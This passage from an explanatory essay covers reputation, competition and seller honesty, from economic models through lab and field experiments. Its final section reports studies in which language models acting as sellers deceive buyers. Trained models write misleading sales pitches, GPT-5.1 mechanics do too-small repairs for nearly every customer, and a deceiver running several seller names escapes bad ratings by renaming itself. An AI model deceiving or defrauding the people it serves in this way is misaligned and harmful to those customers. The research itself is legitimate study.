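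Sometimes a premium would keep a firm honest but is more than customers will pay. Suppose good boots are worth 15 to a customer and inferior ones 8. Inferior boots, honestly sold as such for 6, leave her 2 better off. Good boots leave her 4.56 better off at a price of 10.44, but only 1 better off at 14. At 14 she buys the inferior pair, and the market for good boots disappears, even though she would have paid what they cost to make.

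A minimum quality standard can help here even though each firm has its own reputation. If the law bans boots that cost less than 8 to make, cheating saves only 2 a pair. The price that keeps an impatient firm honest then falls from 14 to 12, and good boots leave the customer 3 better off. Shapiro finds that the best standard excludes some products that people would have liked to buy, so customers who wanted the cheapest boots lose out.

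### New firms and new names

In Shapiro's model, new firms don't compete away the profit on each sale and push the price back towards 10, because they first have to earn customers' trust at a loss. Customers assume that an unknown firm's boots are inferior and pay only 6 for them. A newcomer that wants a good reputation must sell them good boots, which cost it 10 a pair, so it loses 4 a pair in its first year. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the premium of 0.44 in every later year is worth 4 when the firm starts, which just offsets that loss. The premium therefore gives newcomers only a normal return on their investment in a reputation.

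The initial loss also protects customers from cheats who change their names. A firm that sold good boots for a year, cheated in the next and then started again under a new name would lose 4 in the first year and make 4.44 in the second. That 4.44 is worth 4 in the first year, so the firm would gain nothing. If customers trusted new names immediately, the same firm could charge 10.44 every year for bad boots that cost it 6. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat cannot return under another name. *Competition, Reputation and Cheating* (2009) describes a market without such protection, where cheats can enter, fool even rational customers and leave when customers find out.

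Klein and Leffler give a different reason why the premium doesn't make firms rich. Firms compete for customers by spending money on things that lose their value if the firm loses its good name, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Customers who see this spending can infer that the firm expects to be in business long enough to recover it. On this view, even an advertisement that says nothing about the product can show customers that the firm has something to lose. A celebrity endorsement can do this even if the celebrity doesn't use the product, and it helps if people know that the firm paid a large fee.

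In *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, Rasmusen and Perri (2000) object that this doesn't explain why a firm would give up its profit. If customers already know what boots cost to make, they can tell from the price alone that honesty pays, so a costly sign adds nothing. Firms could then keep their profits even though others were free to enter. Rasmusen and Perri show that the spending makes sense if customers don't know firms' costs and some firms can make good boots more cheaply than others. The efficient firms spend enough to show that their margin is large, and the others cannot afford to copy them.

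### Kranton's objection

Kranton asks why an established firm would not undercut its rivals. Suppose every boot maker charges 10.44, and one with 100 customers cuts its price to 10.20 for a single year. The cut attracts 50 new customers, who stay when the price goes back up. The firm earns 30 instead of 44 that year, but the new customers' future margins are worth 200 to it, so the cut is profitable.

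The plan works only if customers believe that the cheaper boots are good, and Kranton argues that they should. Once 150 customers have paid, the firm would save 4 on each pair by cheating, or 600 in total, but it would lose future margins on those customers that are also worth 600. When it charged 10.44 and had 100 customers, both sums were 400, so its incentive to be honest is as strong as before. This year's price doesn't affect that incentive, because the firm keeps the money whether it makes good boots or bad ones. Whether customers can trust it depends on the prices it will charge in future.

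Every other firm can make the same calculation. If they all charge more than 10.44, undercutting is profitable for the same reason, and if they all charge less, none would lose enough by cheating to make honesty worthwhile. So no price for good boots can last. Firms sell only inferior boots, and customers who expect this pay 6 for them.

Kranton's result requires two conditions. First, the price cut must win enough lasting customers to repay the money the firm gives up. A firm gains little by undercutting if shoppers go wherever boots are cheapest each year. Second, the cut must not attract too many customers relative to the firm's future business. If only 10 of the 50 new customers would stay, cheating would still save 600 but would cost the firm only 440 in future margins, so it would cheat, and sensible customers would avoid the sale. If either condition fails, undercutting doesn't pay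 and the premium can survive.

The result also assumes that rivals don't punish a firm for cutting its price. If they would all respond with a price war, the firm might not cut its price.

Here an honest discount is enough to remove the reason for honesty, whereas in the common argument about deceptive firms, honest firms face rivals that deceive. Although each boot maker has its own reputation, the high price is also a kind of commons, because they all rely on it and each gains by undercutting it. An ordinary price war benefits customers, but in this one they lose the chance to buy good boots.

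Kranton thinks the argument may help justify trade associations that limit competition. Medieval guilds had rules against deception. German butchers could not mix worm-eaten meat into sausages or pump water into carcasses to make them heavier. In fourteenth-century Fez, guilds displayed defective goods on a pillory with the maker's name, so the whole city knew whom to avoid. The guilds also limited the number of apprentices in each workshop and banned work after nightfall. Exposing cheats would not have been enough if competition had left honest rivals no profit to protect, so Kranton thinks these limits may have helped maintain quality.

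American courts take the opposite view. In 1978, a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe construction. The court refused to consider a defence that competition itself was harmful, but Kranton's model implies that such a defence could sometimes be right.

The evidence Kranton cites is thin and mixed. One study found that advertising lowered both the price and the quality of American optometrists' services, and another found that more profitable airlines had better safety records. But a British study found that competition in routine legal work lowered prices and made clients more satisfied. These studies are about quality in general, and poor quality is deceptive only if customers expected something better.

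A guild that could fix prices would also have no reason to stop at the price that keeps its members honest. Boot makers could agree to charge almost 13, even though 10.44 would be enough to keep them honest, and customers would still buy because inferior boots at 6 are slightly worse value. Nearly all the benefit of honesty would then go to the guild. Kranton acknowledges that limiting competition has drawbacks, and argues only that the benefits may sometimes outweigh them.

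### Why buyers might distrust a low price

Customers may be right to suspect a discount if they think it will last. A boot maker that charged 10.20 every year would have future margins worth only 1.80 per customer, while cheating would save it 4. Kranton's firm is trustworthy because it will raise its price again next year, but a shopper cannot know that from the price tag.

In Fedele and Tedeschi (2014), *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, customers take any undercutting as a sign that the firm is about to cheat. A firm that cuts its price therefore loses customers, and the premium survives. This suspicion can be self-fulfilling. If each customer expects everyone else to stay away, she expects the firm to have too little future business to make honesty worthwhile, so she stays away too.

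This answers Kranton only if customers do think this way, and Fedele and Tedeschi acknowledge that different beliefs would lead to different outcomes. In their main model, they also assume that customers refuse anything below a socially accepted level of quality, and that people find out sooner when a large firm cheats than when a small one does. The quality that firms can credibly promise therefore falls as more firms divide the market. New firms stop entering when one more would push quality below the accepted level, which happens after six firms in one of their numerical examples. When they assume instead that small firms are easier to catch, quality rises as firms enter and nothing limits their number.

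Customers' suspicion of low prices can protect inefficient firms. Rasmusen and Perri show that a market could consist entirely of such firms, because customers would take a more efficient newcomer's lower price as a sign of inferior goods. The market could also have no firms, because if customers expect every firm to cheat, a firm has no reputation to protect and would cheat.

A few large firms might protect the premium themselves. According to Fedele and Tedeschi, Dana and Fong (2011) show that high quality can survive in such a market if rivals punish a firm for cutting its price and customers punish it for cutting its quality. This requires the firms to cooperate on prices, which competition authorities try to prevent.

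### Why a firm needs rivals to stay careful

A firm without rivals doesn't have to worry about being undercut, but it may stop trying once it has a good name, like the limousine driver with a perfect record. Customers who have had years of good service blame an occasional bad result on bad luck and keep paying almost as much, so the firm loses little when it fails.

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, takes this argument from the economist Bengt Holmström and shows how competition can prevent the decline. Customers with a choice compare a firm with its rivals. Even if they are nearly sure that the firm is competent, they may leave after one failure if a similar firm has never failed. An established firm therefore has a reason to take care every time.

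In Hörner's model, some firms are able to do better work by taking care, and others are not. Suppose a successful job is worth $100 to a customer and a failed one is worth nothing. An able firm succeeds 70 percent of the time if it takes care, which costs it $10 a job, and 35 percent of the time if it doesn't. Other firms always succeed 35 percent of the time. One newcomer in twenty is able. Hörner describes an equilibrium in which able firms always take care and customers leave a firm as soon as it fails. With these numbers, prices rise with a firm's record:

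| Successes in a row | Customers' estimate that the firm is able | Price of a job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −$10.00 |
| 3 | 30% | −$1.38 |
| 5 | 63% | $10.21 |
| 10 | 98% | $22.61 |

A newcomer has to pay people to try it, which discourages firms that intend to take the money and disappear. A firm with ten successes earns $12.61 above the cost of taking care, so it has a lot to lose. Its customers could switch to a cheaper firm with a shorter record and be equally well off on average, so they have no reason to forgive a failure.

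The drawback is that customers cannot tell bad luck from carelessness. An able firm that always takes care still fails three times in ten, so fewer than 3 percent of such firms reach ten successes in a row. Hörner also describes markets in which a firm can keep some customers after a failure by lowering its price. But failure then costs the firm less, so it has less reason to take care.

Two firms can be enough to produce this effect. In Rob and Sekiguchi (2001), *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover*, all customers buy from one firm until its quality falls below what they will tolerate, then all switch to its rival. The firm with the customers invests in quality to keep them, while the other does the minimum and waits for its turn. The outcome falls short of the best possible one even if the firms are extremely patient.

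Hörner's model leaves Kranton's difficulty unresolved, because it too assumes that customers take an unexpected price cut as a sign of poor work. But it shows that competition can weaken a firm's incentive to be honest, by reducing the profit it would lose by cheating, and can also strengthen that incentive, by making customers more willing to leave a firm that cheats. The experimental markets in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* had lower prices and better quality with four sellers than with one, which suggests that the second effect can be stronger when buyers see every seller's record.

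Customers in many markets know less than that. Hörner warns that competition is unlikely to make a difference when customers have poor information and firms have only limited and costly control over quality. In the simplest version of the model, where only firms that have never failed stay in business, even a small cost of changing firms can eventually undo the effect. Once customers are almost certain all the surviving firms are able, one failure hardly changes their opinion of a firm, so switching no longer seems worth the trouble.

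## Experiments and field studies of competition and honesty

Most real markets have both price competition and customers who are free to leave, which makes it hard to tell how much each affects honesty. Laboratory experiments can separate the two effects.

### Choosing a seller

Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, began with a market in which buyers could not tell sellers apart. Each buyer decided whether to trust a seller, who could then treat the buyer fairly or earn more by cheating. Sellers tended to cheat, and buyers tended not to trust them.

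When buyers could recognise sellers, efficiency quadrupled, but only to a third of the maximum, which implies about a twelfth in the anonymous market. Showing buyers every seller's complete history made no further difference, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. But when buyers could also choose their seller, the trust problem almost disappeared, even if they knew only how each seller had treated them in the past.

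A buyer who must deal with one particular seller can punish cheating only by refusing to buy, which means giving up any good purchase she might have made. If she can buy from another seller, she loses nothing by punishing a cheat. This supports Hörner's argument that firms take more care when their customers can go elsewhere.

### What price-cutting changes

In those markets, sellers could not change their prices. A follow-up study, *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, let sellers change them and found that price competition lowered efficiency because buyers gave too little attention to reputation. Huck, Ruchala and Tyran's *Pricing and Trust* (2007) is an early account of the experiment.

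The 288 participants played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 30 rounds, and everyone could see each seller's record. At a price $p$, a buyer who trusted a seller earned $85-p$ if the product was good and $60-p$ if it was bad. The seller earned $p-30$ from a good product and $p-5$ from a bad one, so cheating always moved 25 points from the buyer to the seller. A buyer could instead choose a plain item of known quality, which gave her 20 points and the seller 15.

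In half of the markets, the computer assigned each buyer to a seller in every round. In the other half, buyers chose. Sellers either set their own prices, between 40 and 85, or had to charge 55:

| Market | Average price asked | Buyers who trusted a seller | Trusting buyers who got a good product | All buyers who got a good product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned seller, free prices | 59.60 | 36% | 60% | 22% |
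| Assigned seller, fixed price | 55 | 51% | 73% | 37% |
| Choice of seller, free prices | 47.06 | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Choice of seller, fixed price | 55 | 90% | 94% | 85% |

The two studies are therefore compatible. Letting buyers choose their seller made trade far more honest, whether or not prices were fixed. Letting sellers cut prices took away some of this benefit, but the market with both kinds of competition still did much better than either market where buyers could not choose.

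In the second half of the experiment, buyers paid only 40.76 on average in the market where sellers set their own prices and buyers chose among them. At that price a bad product left a buyer with about 19 points, almost as much as the plain item did, so she had little reason to check a seller's record. An honest seller earned about 11 points, less than she would have earned by selling the plain item. At the fixed price of 55, a bad product left the buyer with 5 points and an honest sale earned the seller 25. Sellers had more to lose by cheating when they could not cut prices, as the theory of the honesty premium predicts.

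When sellers could set their own prices, buyers who had a choice of sellers bought from the cheapest one 85 percent of the time and from the one with the best record 58 percent of the time. Honest sellers charged 42.42 on average, less than the 44.35 charged by sellers who delivered bad products.

The evidence that price-cutting does harm is weaker than the evidence that choice helps. The experiment had only nine markets of each kind. The fall in quality from 94 to 80 percent is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the fall in the last column from 85 to 68 percent is not. A 2015 version of *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* adds that quality also dropped when the experimenters fixed the price too low. This supports the explanation, because it shows that low prices can reduce quality even when sellers don't choose them.

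Buyers gained from the price war. They earned an average of 1,058 points over the 30 rounds with free prices, compared with 831 with fixed prices, while sellers earned 504 with free prices and 758 with fixed prices. Cheating in this game does not reduce the combined earnings of buyers and sellers, so lower efficiency here means fewer honest purchases. Huck and colleagues blame buyers' obsession with price for their disappointments, but saving 12 points on every purchase outweighs an occasional loss of 25.

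The sellers' honesty collapsed in the last round or two, when a good record could no longer bring them business, so competition had not made them more trustworthy in general. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, suspect that some sellers in the 2012 study were also returning a favour to the buyers who had trusted them. The collapse suggests that the prospect of future business mattered more, at least in the follow-up.

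### When customers don't know what they need

Buyers in these experiments always found out when a seller had cheated. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) studied markets in which buyers often could not tell whether they had been cheated. The 936 participants, all students, played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers.

The sellers can be thought of as mechanics. Each customer's car has either a minor or a major fault, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only a minor fault, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes either. A working car is worth 10 to the customer. If the customer and mechanic do not trade, each gets 1.6.

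The mechanic can cheat by doing too small a repair (undertreatment), doing a bigger repair than the car needs (overtreatment), or doing a minor repair and charging for a major one (overcharging). The customer sees only the bill and whether the car works.

A mechanic who cared only about money would always do the minor repair and charge for the major one. That would fix the car half of the time, so the service would be worth 5 on average. A customer who could get 1.6 without trading would pay at most 3.4, or 3 because prices had to be whole numbers. The mechanic would then earn 1, less than the 1.6 he could also get without trading, so nobody should trade.

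In fact, customers went to a mechanic 45 percent of the time. Just over a quarter of the mechanics gave every customer the right repair in all 16 rounds, although nothing obliged them to. But so many others cheated that customers earned only 1.0 on average and would have earned more by never going to a mechanic.

Dulleck and colleagues then changed four features of the market, separately and in every combination. Liability obliged mechanics to fix the fault. Verifiability let customers see which repair the mechanic had done, which prevented overcharging. Reputation let customers recognise a mechanic they had used before, though they could not see how the mechanic had treated anyone else. Competition let them compare the prices of all four mechanics and choose one. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved:

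| Protection | Assigned mechanic, anonymous | Assigned mechanic, recognisable | Choice of mechanic, anonymous | Choice of mechanic, recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. When customers had no protection, competition brought in more of them and lowered the average bill from 7.08 to 5.35, but it did not raise the gains from trade. Among customers with a major fault, the share who got only a minor repair rose from 53 to 73 percent, although this increase is not statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, competition neither reduced nor increased fraud.

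Under liability, mechanics repaired the cars but still overcharged. Where liability was the only protection, about three quarters of the customers who needed and received a minor repair paid for a major one, and competition hardly changed that. Overcharging moves money from customer to mechanic but wastes nothing, so a market can score 92 percent in the table even if most of its mechanics bill for repairs they did not make. Liability is also hard to impose on some services, such as medical treatment, because a court cannot easily check whether a patient is still in pain.

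In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. Two of the researchers had earlier suggested that mechanics could put the replaced parts in the boot of the car, so that customers could see what they had paid for. The experiment indicates that this does little good by itself, since customers can't tell from a worn part whether the mechanic left another fault unrepaired. Verifiability did help once customers could choose their mechanic, but the market still achieved less than half its potential.

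Reputation mattered less than in the experiments by Huck and colleagues. In the unprotected market, it reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent but did not reduce undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that a good reputation is worth less when cheating can go unnoticed. For example, a mechanic who always does the minor repair will satisfy every customer with a minor fault.

### Cheats who cut their prices

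Mimra and colleagues used the same kind of market to test whether price competition itself encourages fraud. Customers could always choose and recognise their expert, and experts had no liability. In some markets the experts set their own prices, and in others the experimenters fixed them.

Experts undertreated and overcharged customers significantly more often when they could compete on price. Experts who had undertreated customers asked for lower prices in later rounds, and in the early rounds their victims returned to them more often than victims did under fixed prices. The difference in fraud between free and fixed prices was about twice as large as in the experiment by Huck and colleagues.

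Dishonest experts can thus keep customers despite a bad record by offering a discount. This can force honest experts to cut their own prices to keep customers, so they earn less from honest work. The result could be a race to the bottom, although the overall fraud rates don't show whether individual experts turned dishonest because their rivals had.

When experts could set their own prices, they overcharged significantly more if customers could see everyone's past dealings than if customers could see only their own. Mimra and colleagues think the extra information intensified price competition.

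In a field experiment, Henry Schneider took a car with known defects to garages. At some he gave a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic, while at others he said he was about to move away. Unnecessary repairs and missed defects were widespread, and Schneider found no evidence that the prospect of repeat business reduced them.

### Forty-five tests of one question

So far, we have considered whether honesty is profitable. Competition might also make people less inclined to be honest for its own sake. To test this, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent research teams to design online experiments comparing people who were competing with people who were not. The organisers chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working experiments. These involved 18,123 people, or about 400 per design.

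In one experiment, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and earned 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. The researchers knew how many puzzles each person had solved, so they could measure lying. In another experiment, people positioned sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity.

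On average, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, this moves the average person from the 50th to about the 47th percentile of the non-competing group. The effect is statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. But the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect when analysed on their own.

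The results varied more between designs than chance can explain. Seven of the 45 found that competition made behaviour worse, two found that it improved behaviour, and the rest found no significant effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

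This is a reason to be cautious about any single experiment, including those on sellers and mechanics. The benefits of choosing a seller and of liability are large enough that a different design would probably not reverse them. The harm from price-cutting is less certain, though Mimra and colleagues found it in a different game.

The average also doesn't separate caring less about honesty from responding to a larger reward for lying. In the competitive version of the puzzle contest, a lie could earn an extra 70 pence, so people may have lied more for the money while caring just as much about honesty. The participants were also strangers doing a short online task, so the result is weak evidence about a shop that needs its customers to come back.

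One of the 45 designs suggests that losing may increase dishonesty more than competing does. According to The Conversation (2023), people who lost a number-guessing game became more dishonest afterwards, while winners behaved as before. The effect on losers was 0.34 standard deviations, four times the average across all designs. This fits Shleifer's idea that people give up less for a clear conscience when they have less, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis and nobody had yet replicated it.

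### Genuine medicine in Uganda

If honesty can be profitable, an honest newcomer might change how established sellers behave. Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2022), in *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, tested this in rural Uganda, where many drug shops sold fake (counterfeit or substandard) antimalarial medicine. In an early version of the study, Svensson and colleagues sent undercover shoppers to buy samples and tested them with Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a substance by how it scatters light. They found fakes at 37 percent of the shops.

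The experiment covered about 100 villages. In half of them, chosen at random, a non-profit began selling genuine antimalarial drugs door to door, with a subsidy that cut the price by 20 to 25 percent. In early results from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the share of drug shops selling fakes fell by 20 percentage points from an original 37 percent. The shops' prices fell by 18 percent, and the use of antimalarial medicine rose by 39 percent.

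Björkman-Nyqvist and colleagues found that some shops selling poor drugs closed and others switched to better drugs. This reverses the common argument about deceptive firms, because an honest seller's low prices put pressure on the dishonest ones.

The shops had a reason to improve only if customers could notice the difference. Families judge an antimalarial drug partly by whether the patient recovers, but someone who is wrong about what causes malaria may misread a recovery or a relapse and so learn little about the drug. In villages where many people held such false beliefs, the newcomer did less to improve the quality of the shops' drugs. Whether a bad drug is an experience good or close to a credence good can therefore depend on how well the customer understands the disease.

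The experiment cannot show whether shops were responding to the newcomer's quality or to its low price, because the newcomer offered both. The newcomer was also subsidized, and an honest firm that had to cover its own costs could have gone bankrupt before the fakes disappeared.

### A pharmacy chain in India

In *The Market for High-Quality Medicine* (2019), Daniel Bennett and Wesley Yin studied what happened in Hyderabad when a pharmacy chain opened branches near small independent pharmacies. Because of its size, the chain could supply good drugs at lower cost than its rivals.

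After the chain arrived, drug quality at the existing pharmacies improved by about 5 percent relative to pharmacies elsewhere, and their prices fell by about 2 percent. The improvement was no smaller in poorer neighbourhoods. Bennett and Yin infer that customers could tell to some extent which drugs were better, since otherwise the independent pharmacies would have gained nothing by stocking them.

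These effects are much smaller than those in Uganda, and the chain chose where to open, so other changes in those neighbourhoods could explain some of them. But the chain needed no subsidy. Its rivals improved quality while cutting prices, which we would not expect from Kranton's model. This may be because a chain has one name to protect across many neighbourhoods, so it can be trustworthy even with low profit margins. Independent pharmacies would then have to match its quality as well as its prices.

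### Watermelons with a brand

In *Melons as Lemons*, an experiment in 60 retail markets in a large Chinese city, Jie Bai found that honesty can disappear even when it is profitable. Sellers knew much more than buyers about how sweet each watermelon was, but they didn't sort the fruit or charge more for the better ones.

Bai gave sellers in 40 of the markets, chosen at random, a way to brand their best melons. Some received ordinary stickers, which were already common and which cheats often copied. Others received a label cut into the rind by laser. The laser label led sellers to provide sweeter melons and raised their profits on sales. Buyers had seen so many worthless stickers that they were slower to trust them, so a seller who used them honestly would have had to wait a long time for any reward.

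When Bai withdrew the support, all the markets went back to how they had been. Bai estimates that the extra profit from quality was too small to cover an individual seller's fixed cost of laser labelling, so the sellers had not simply failed to notice that quality paid. A large firm could have spread that cost over many more melons, as a pharmacy chain can spread the cost of checking its drugs over many branches.

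Small sellers could share a laser, but then they might also share a brand, and each would be tempted to put the label on bland fruit. Bai's analysis suggests that a subsidy while sellers build their reputations could leave buyers and sellers better off overall. But sellers went back to their old practices, so a short subsidy may not be enough if the running costs remain.

### When trust lasts

In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) tested whether greater trust has lasting benefits, as Chisik's model of exporting countries suggests it can. They studied employers and workers rather than sellers and customers, but the problem is similar because an employer pays a wage without knowing how hard the worker will work.

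Each market had seven employers and ten workers and ran for 15 rounds. An employer offered a wage and requested an effort level from 1 to 9, but the worker could choose a different level. An effort of $e$ gave the employer a $10e$ percent chance of receiving 100; otherwise the employer received 10. The employer saw only the payoff, so could not tell whether a low one was due to low effort or bad luck.

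To raise or lower trust, Bartling and colleagues showed employers a real example from an earlier experiment before they began. Some saw a market in which well-paid workers had worked hard. Others saw one in which workers had made little effort whatever they earned. The researchers then compared what happened under three sets of rules:

| Rules | Effect of higher initial trust |
|---|---|
| Employers can break their wage promises and cannot recognise workers | None |
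| Employers must pay the promised wage but cannot recognise workers | Gains that fade |
| Employers must pay the promised wage and can recognise workers | Large, lasting gains |

When wage promises were not binding, employers often broke them, and even workers who would have rewarded a good wage with hard work soon stopped trying. Binding promises solved that problem, and trusting employers then offered higher wages. Some workers worked hard in return, but too many took the money and did little. Employers couldn't tell who had done what, so they gradually learned that higher wages weren't profitable.

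Once employers who began with more trust could recognise workers, they could offer high wages to those with good results and avoid the others. Employers who began with little trust could have done the same, but they offered low wages from the start, so they never found out which workers would have repaid higher wages. Both outcomes were stable under the same rules, and only the employers' first impressions differed.

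This may help explain what happened to the watermelons. Customers in the laser markets had tasted better fruit and had reason to trust the sellers who supplied it. But when the labels disappeared, they could no longer use what they had learned to pick out a good melon.

Bartling and colleagues also tried a fourth set of rules, which let every employer see every worker's past results. Under these rules, a market could do well even if employers began with little trust. Public records did not help in this way in the experiment by Mimra and colleagues, where customers could not detect overcharging and experts with bad records could win business by cutting their prices.

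## AI agents as sellers, and competition between AI assistants

All the buyers and sellers in these experiments were people. Since 2025, researchers have run similar markets with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because companies have begun using these models to write product listings and advise shoppers. A simulated market is cheap to run, and the researchers can see every lie. But a model's behaviour depends on its training and instructions, so a result for one model may not hold for another, let alone for people.

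### Training a model on what customers choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win customers makes it less honest. They used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

The model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two sales pitches for it, with instructions to stay true to the description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty different customers, who each chose the product they would buy. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers had chosen. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. After training on 1,024 products, the model wrote pitches for 1,024 others, and GPT-4o checked these for misrepresentation.

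| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's headline pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent increased misrepresentation by less than 6 percent. The 14 percent figure is for Llama, whose share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more in 1,024. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by as much as 57 percent, but its pitches hardly sold any better.

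Even Llama's three extra pitches are doubtful, because only one of GPT-4o's three gradings showed a rise, from 1.76 to 2.73 percent. The other two gave 2.54 percent both before and after training.

The evidence is stronger in a second version of the experiment, which described customers by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by short biographies. In that version, Llama's share of misleading pitches rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent with the second training method, and the increase appeared in all three gradings. With the same method, Qwen won almost 58 percent of its contests, but its misrepresentation barely changed. Training on customers' choices can therefore make a model more deceptive, though a model can also learn to sell more without deceiving more.

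The results for social media posts were just as mixed. The share of posts with figures that were not in the original news article rose from 1.66 to as much as 4.79 percent for Qwen, but fell from 7.78 to as little as 5.53 percent for Llama.

One trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simulated customers could not object, because they only compared two pitches and never received a product. No seller could gain or lose a reputation, so the experiment resembles the olive oil market in which customers never find out. It can show what happens when sellers learn only from first impressions, but not whether disappointed customers would have made the same sellers more honest. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims.

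El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, who didn't receive the products either and who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices. Each model learned from contests between its own pitches, so no seller lowered its standards because a rival had, although El and Zou call the result a race to the bottom.

### Buyers who deal with the same sellers again

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) let buyers learn from experience. They had GPT-5.1 play both the mechanics and the customers in the credence-goods game that Dulleck and colleagues had run with students.

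When buyers had no protection, GPT-5.1 sellers gave only a minor repair to 99.8 percent of buyers with a major fault, compared with 73 percent in the student markets. When buyers could recognise sellers they had used before, the figure was 87 percent, compared with 64 percent for students. Nobody had told the GPT-5.1 sellers to be selfish. Most buyers stayed away until the sellers cut their prices, then came back and kept buying despite the fraud. They also concentrated on the cheapest offers, so a seller with any customers had about three of the market's four buyers, twice as many as in the student markets.

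In one version of the game, customers can see which repair they got, so a mechanic must charge the price for that repair. Buyers could therefore tell from the prices which repair earned the mechanic more, but they overlooked this. In single-round markets, sellers without a stated goal charged about 4 for a minor repair, which cost them 2, and about 7 for a major one, which cost them 6. They earned more from the minor repair, so they had no reason to do the major one, yet every buyer went to them. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings charged about 5 and 9, which earned them the same profit on either repair and gave them no reason to cheat. No buyer chose them, although an honest repair at those prices would have left a buyer with 3 on average, compared with 1 from the cheaper sellers. Buyers were right to be wary of the more expensive sellers, because both groups of sellers intended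 to cheat regardless of these incentives.

The effect of reputation on buyers' earnings is harder to interpret. Buyers who could recognise sellers earned more when the sellers had no stated goal and less when the sellers were told to be selfish. But nearly all the repairs were minor, so buyers' earnings depended mainly on how many buyers happened to have a minor fault. The design called for half, but the reported prices and earnings suggest that the share ranged from about half to nearly three quarters, which could account for much of the apparent effect.

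The sellers' instructions mattered far more than reputation. When Erlei and Meub told them to care only about fairness, or only about the combined earnings of buyer and seller, undertreatment almost disappeared. But a company that uses such a seller chooses its instructions, and in the unprotected market with anonymous sellers, fair sellers roughly broke even while selfish ones earned 1.3 a round. When buyers could see which repair they got, fair sellers earned 0.85 and selfish ones 0.54. All sellers in each market had the same instructions, so we don't know how a fair seller would do against selfish rivals.

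### Deceivers with several names

Buyers in that game knew only their own history. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) also gave buyers public ratings. Twelve sellers, all run by Gemini 3 Flash, offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different name and writing style for each seller. Buyers rated a car after buying it, and a seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. If the rating under one of the deceiver's names fell below 30 percent, the deceiver replaced that name with a new one, which started at 80 percent.

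Karten and colleagues tested three models as buyers: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The deceiver took less than 5 percent of revenue when three of the twelve sellers were deceptive, and between 10 and 17 percent when nine were. In markets with Gemini buyers, honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 40 and 50 percent, but the buyers made little systematic use of the difference.

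Still, buyers could protect themselves to some extent, since deceptive sellers made up three quarters of all sellers but took at most a sixth of the revenue. Buyers became more cautious as deception spread, and bids fell from about ten a round to six. The number of honest sellers fell further, from nine to three, so the drop in bids does not by itself show damage to a shared reputation. If bids were divided in the same way as revenue, each honest seller received about 1.1 bids a round when there were nine of them and at least 1.6 when there were three. The remaining honest sellers therefore did better, and the deceiver mainly harmed buyers.

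The deceiver had an advantage because a new name came with a good rating. In Shapiro's model, newcomers must first sell good products at a loss, which makes it unprofitable to cheat and start again under another name. A marketplace could provide some of this protection by giving new sellers a lower rating, but this would also make it harder for honest newcomers to start.

Instructions helped the buyers too. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and rating, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by about 30 percent in markets with six deceptive sellers.

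In a separate game without deception, five firms sold identical goods, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three firms. On average, 87 percent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 percent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, mostly after cutting prices below cost to undercut one another. No firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. Sellers that price below cost have no honesty premium to lose, so reputation might also be less effective at keeping Gemini and GPT sellers honest. Karten and colleagues did not test this by combining the two games.

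### Making sellers pay for false claims

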